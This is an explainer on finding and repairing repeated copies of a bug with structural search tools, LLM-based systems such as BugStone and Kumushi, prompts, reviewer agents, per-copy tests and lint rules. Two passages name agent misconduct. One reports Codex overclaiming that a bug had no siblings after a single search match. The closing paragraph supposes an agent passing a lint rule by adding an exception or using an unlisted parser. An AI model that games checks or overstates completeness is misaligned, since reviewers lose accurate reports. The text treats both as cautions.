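### Searching by structure and following values

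A structural search tool reads code as a parsed program, so line breaks, spacing and comments don't matter. Semgrep is a widely used example. Its patterns look like ordinary code with placeholders, and this one describes the online shop's faulty null check:

```
$X != null || $X.$METHOD(...)
```

`$X` can stand for any variable, but it must stand for the same one in both places. The pattern therefore finds `giftOrder != null || giftOrder.isPaid()` and skips the correct expression `coupon != null || customer.isMember()`. A text search for `!= null ||` would return both. The pattern still misses the version that uses `Objects.nonNull`, so someone has to think of that variant and add a pattern for it.

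CodeQL, another common tool for variant analysis, converts a codebase into a database that developers can query. Its queries can follow data flow, the path a value takes through a program. For example, a query can connect `readNumber` to the line that stores its result as a price, even when the two are in different files. But the query can miss the connection if the value passes through another service or an encoded format.

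*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) notes that both tools handle large codebases well once someone has written suitable rules, but that writing and maintaining the rules is manual work. Reviewers also often need more context than the match itself to tell a real bug from harmless code. Agents may be able to do some of this work, and several research systems already use language models to write CodeQL queries.

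Agents can also use such tools while they make repairs. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis*, a 2026 paper, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for searching the structure of libxml2, a library of 1,574 files. The agent repaired a known overflow with a patch very similar to the maintainers' patch. This single demonstration involved a bug in one named function, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps an agent find copies of a bug.

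Some siblings require reading the code, whichever search tool is used. Zhu's five database writes without an invalidation call are an example. A structural search can list every function that writes to the database and doesn't contain an invalidation call. But some of those functions may not need the call, and others may have a caller that makes it.

#### Coccinelle: one change for every match

Coccinelle is a tool for C code that both finds and edits the matches. Linux kernel developers use it to make the same change in many files. The developer writes a semantic patch, which resembles an ordinary patch but applies wherever the code has the same structure. This one would repair the faulty length check in the television drivers:

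```
@@
struct dvb_diseqc_master_cmd *m;
@@
- m->msg_len > 15
+ m->msg_len > sizeof(m->msg)
```

The lines between the `@@` marks let `m` stand for any pointer to a DiSEqC message, so the semantic patch corrects copies with renamed variables. It leaves alone an identical-looking check on another type of message, which might have room for 15 bytes. It also won't change the driver that shortens long messages with `min(m->msg_len, 15)`, and the drivers with no length check need a separate rule.

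Bai and colleagues list Coccinelle among the tools that deal with the kernel's unwritten rules. Coccinelle makes every edit in the same way, whereas an agent editing 40 files one at a time might make a mistake in one. But a mistake in the semantic patch also reaches every match, and someone has to learn the notation. It would be sensible for an agent to draft the semantic patch and a person to check it and a few of the resulting edits, though none of the studies here tested that.

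### What happens when models search for copies

The study by Wu, Xiao and colleagues comes closest to testing this procedure. Their system, BugStone, starts with a patch for one copy of a bug. A language model turns the patch into a rule, an ordinary program lists every place that uses the same function, and the model then checks each place separately.

In one example, a kernel driver failed to check whether `create_singlethread_workqueue` had run out of memory. Developers had fixed this mistake 16 separate times. BugStone listed 197 uses of the function and flagged ten, so a developer would have had to read only those ten. The researchers read them and found four real violations, three of them like the original bug.

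The researchers also measured how much it helps to tell a model what to look for. They collected 80 repeated mistakes in the kernel and gave models the faulty and repaired versions of 770 pieces of code. A model earned credit for a piece only if it judged both versions correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

| What the model received besides the code | Llama-4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
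| Nothing about the bug | 17.3% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| A patch for another copy | 63.9% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| A rule that BugStone wrote from the patch | 79.1% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| Both the patch and the rule | 77.0% | 80.9% | 84.1% |

This is good evidence for stating the rule. A rule alone worked about as well as the rule and patch together, and needed less than half as much input. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better without help. The test also gave each model the right code, so it measures only step 3 of the procedure, not finding the candidates or repairing them.

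False alarms were much more common in real use. When the researchers applied 135 rules to the whole kernel, BugStone flagged 22,568 of 148,664 candidates. They checked a random sample of 400 and confirmed 246, or 61.5%. In the earlier test, 92.2% of Llama-4's reports had been correct, but half of that code was faulty. Most kernel code is correct, so there are far more chances for false alarms. In one case, BugStone reported that a function failed to free memory, but the function's callers freed it. The researchers also worry that so many reports could overwhelm maintainers.

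When BugStone missed a bug in the test, it was usually because the model hadn't checked every case in the code, especially if the code was long. For example, when a function had several error paths, the model often checked some and skipped others. So even with a clear rule, a model can overlook a copy a few lines from one it has just examined.

#### Agent-run searches on a larger scale

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues extended the system to use agents and to cover many kinds of flaw at once. They derived 1,033 rules from published security fixes. Ordinary software lists the places that match each rule and discards those that a simple check shows to be safe. This step removed 60.6% of about 745,000 candidates without using a model. Agents then examine the rest in small groups.

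The researchers tested the new system on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which developers later found and fixed 64 flaws. It found 33 of them using the small model GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's security harness found 22 with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's harness found 15 and Visa's found 3, both with Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the advantage may come from reporting more, since the new system made 103 reports, OpenAI's made 52, and the other two made at most 26 each. The test also covered only one library, and a report counted as correct if it named the right function, even if it misdescribed the flaw.

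Scanning Pillow, a Python image library, cost about $161 with GPT-5-mini and $900 with GPT-5.5, and the two models reported similar numbers of flaws. A search for copies of one known bug should cost far less because it uses one rule.

The main weakness was the list of candidates. The old version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that developers later disclosed, but 16 never reached a model. The search missed 14 of these, often because no rule covered that kind of flaw, and the safety filter wrongly discarded the other two. Repeating a scan can recover bugs that a model misjudged, because its answers vary from run to run, but it can't recover bugs that were never listed. The money example therefore uses several kinds of search.

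An agent's verdict on a candidate also needs checking. Across 14 projects, the researchers tried to confirm 2,125 reports by running the programs. They rejected 1,099 as harmless or impossible to exploit and found runtime evidence for 644.

These two studies mostly measure how well models find bugs. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also repairs them. It uses two simple detectors to find code that resembles a known vulnerability, then has separate agents confirm the flaw, adapt the existing fix and check the result. The check includes running the detectors again, and any problem goes back to the agent that wrote the fix. The system repaired 51 vulnerabilities in a set of 78 known cases where developers had carried a fix from one project to another, which is harder in some ways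 than repairing a copy in the same codebase. Because the detectors look for similar code, they could miss instances of the same bug that look different.

### Prompts, lists and reviewers

Most developers won't build a system like these, but they can put the same steps in a request:

> Checkout sometimes loses a cent because `checkout.dart` parses the price as floating point. All money must go through `parseCents`. Before you edit anything, list every place in `lib/` that might break this rule, with your verdict on each. Fix the ones you are sure about, search again, and tell me what you searched for and what you left unchanged.

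This prompt states the scope, as Anthropic recommends for Opus 4.8, and tells the agent clearly when to stop. 1Password's results with correct guidance are encouraging, but no one has tested how such a prompt affects unreported copies.

*Beyond Accuracy* proposed the listing step after all four agents left the 16-file JacksonDatabind bug partly unfixed. The agent would first collect all the candidate locations, then verify while editing that it has dealt with each one. The paper doesn't test this. BugStone also lists candidates first, but it uses ordinary software to make the list, whereas an agent making its own can leave places out. The list is also safer in a saved file than in a conversation that the harness may summarise.

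Searching more doesn't guarantee a better repair. In *Beyond Accuracy*, searches of file contents made up 14.6% of Claude Code's actions in failed repairs and 8.9% in successful ones. Harder bugs may need more searching, which would explain the difference, but some of those agents kept searching when they should have been editing.

It's also safer to judge a long list of candidates a few at a time. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues found that when a model changed its verdict on one candidate between runs, it often changed its verdicts on others in the same group. A mistaken assumption can therefore affect a whole group.

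A second agent can review the patch. It should receive the rule and the patch but not the first agent's list, so that it has to choose its own search queries. Any place that appears on only one of the two lists should be checked again. Anthropic advises asking reviewers to report every finding with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the findings afterwards. If the reviewer has to filter its own findings, Anthropic recommends a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause a wrong result, rather than a vague word like "important".

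The review requires another run and produces some false alarms. Since Imbue found that rounds of review and repair could damage working code, the reviewer should report problems without editing the code. The BugStone results support giving a reviewer the rule, but this two-agent arrangement is untested on sibling bugs.

### Tests for every copy

A test for each sibling gives the agent a failure to fix in every place, instead of only in the reported one. For the money bug, a single loop can cover all the forms:

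```
for (final form in moneyForms) {
  test('${form.name} stores 19.99 as 1999 cents', () {
    expect(form.save('19.99'), 1999);
  });
}
```

The project also needs a test that a parcel weight of 2.375 kilograms keeps its last digit, to catch an agent that changes too much. Such tests cover only the places someone has put on the list. They take longer to write when each copy needs its own setup, and a race condition may not fail reliably enough to test this way.

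Each new test should fail before the repair and pass after it, because otherwise it may not be testing the bug. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues go further with security patches. They run the attack on the patched program, where it should fail, then remove the patch and confirm that the attack works again. This rules out a patch that only seems to work because it broke the program. All 23 patches in their trial passed, but only 11 were for an outside project, and the researchers relied on the agent's own record of the results without repeating the runs. The check also covers only the demonstrated attack, so a patch that fixed just one instance of the bug would pass.

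Testing a patch with new inputs can reveal flaws that the original input doesn't. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes inputs to trigger a vulnerability and learns after each attempt which parts of the code the input reached. The agent found almost three times as many inputs that still crashed the patched program as any other agent in the comparison. Some of these inputs may exploit a flaw that the patch wasn't meant to fix, so a person still has to work out what caused each crash.

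### Guiding the agent to the cause

When one mistake has many symptoms, the agent needs help finding the cause more than it needs a list of copies. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called Kumushi. For up to 12 hours, it generates variations on the input that crashed the program and records which functions run each time. It combines this record with the crash report and CodeQL's data-flow results, then gives the agent the 20 functions most likely to be relevant to the bug.

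The researchers compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, using GPT-5.2 for both. In automated tests, 85.4% of Kumushi's patches passed, as did 86.0% of Codex's. Security researchers then examined the passing patches without knowing which system had written them. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's fixed the root cause, against 77.8% of Codex's, a difference small enough to be chance. When they compared patches for the same bug, they preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties, a result unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0065).

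Kumushi's prompt also contained advice on writing good fixes, which Codex didn't get, so the list of functions may not explain all of Kumushi's advantage. Kumushi cost $4.02 per bug on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex, and more of its patches contained unrelated edits (28.3% against 21.6%). There is little evidence that Kumushi helps with siblings. The reviewers classified only three of the 305 patches they examined as incomplete coverage, two from Codex and one from Kumushi.

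While repairing a bug in libxml2, Codex searched the code for `input->cur -=`, found one match, and took this as proof that the bug was nowhere else. It never opened the function that had created the bad state. A single match shows only that the text appears in one place. Before concluding that a bug has no siblings, an agent should try at least one search based on the rule the code breaks rather than the wording of the faulty line.

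Kumushi can also miss the cause of a bug. Another mruby crash came from a mistake in the compiler, but neither the recorded runs nor the data-flow results connected that mistake to the crash. Kumushi added a check where the program crashed. Codex wrote a small tool to display the compiled instructions, found that a jump landed in the wrong place, and traced the error to the compiler.

### Keeping the mistake from coming back

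Even a complete fix doesn't stop someone from making the same mistake in the next feature, which is probably how Zhu's second and third money bugs arose. The team can reduce that risk by moving repeated code into one shared function. This works well when the copies do the same job and should always change together, like the two number-reading functions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for SlopCodeBench. Merging code that only looks alike causes problems. The shared `readNumber`, for example, serves both money and weights, so no single change to it is right for all its callers.

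Sharing code also makes the patch larger and riskier, since a mistake in the shared function affects every caller. It's often better to fix the copies first and merge them in a separate patch, so an urgent fix doesn't wait for a long review. When the bug is a missing check, the team can sometimes add the check to code that every request passes through. If all DiSEqC messages go through common code before they reach a driver, one length check there protects every driver, including future ones.

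A shared function helps only if people use it. Zhu's project already had helper functions and a written rule, but the AI still wrote `double.tryParse`. A lint rule is stricter because it automatically rejects a forbidden pattern, usually each time someone submits a change. Zhu could forbid `double.parse`, `double.tryParse` and `num.parse` throughout `lib/`, with marked exceptions for weights, ratings and coordinates. The team can often turn the structural pattern from the original search into a lint rule. If the harness runs the rule after each edit, the agent learns about the mistake immediately.

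Shared functions and lint rules are plausible remedies, but none of the studies here measured how they affect repeated mistakes by agents. Lint rules also produce some of the same false alarms as a text search, and every legitimate use needs an exception. An agent could get the check to pass by marking a money field as an exception or switching to a parsing function that the rule doesn't mention, so reviewers should read each new exception as carefully as the code it covers.
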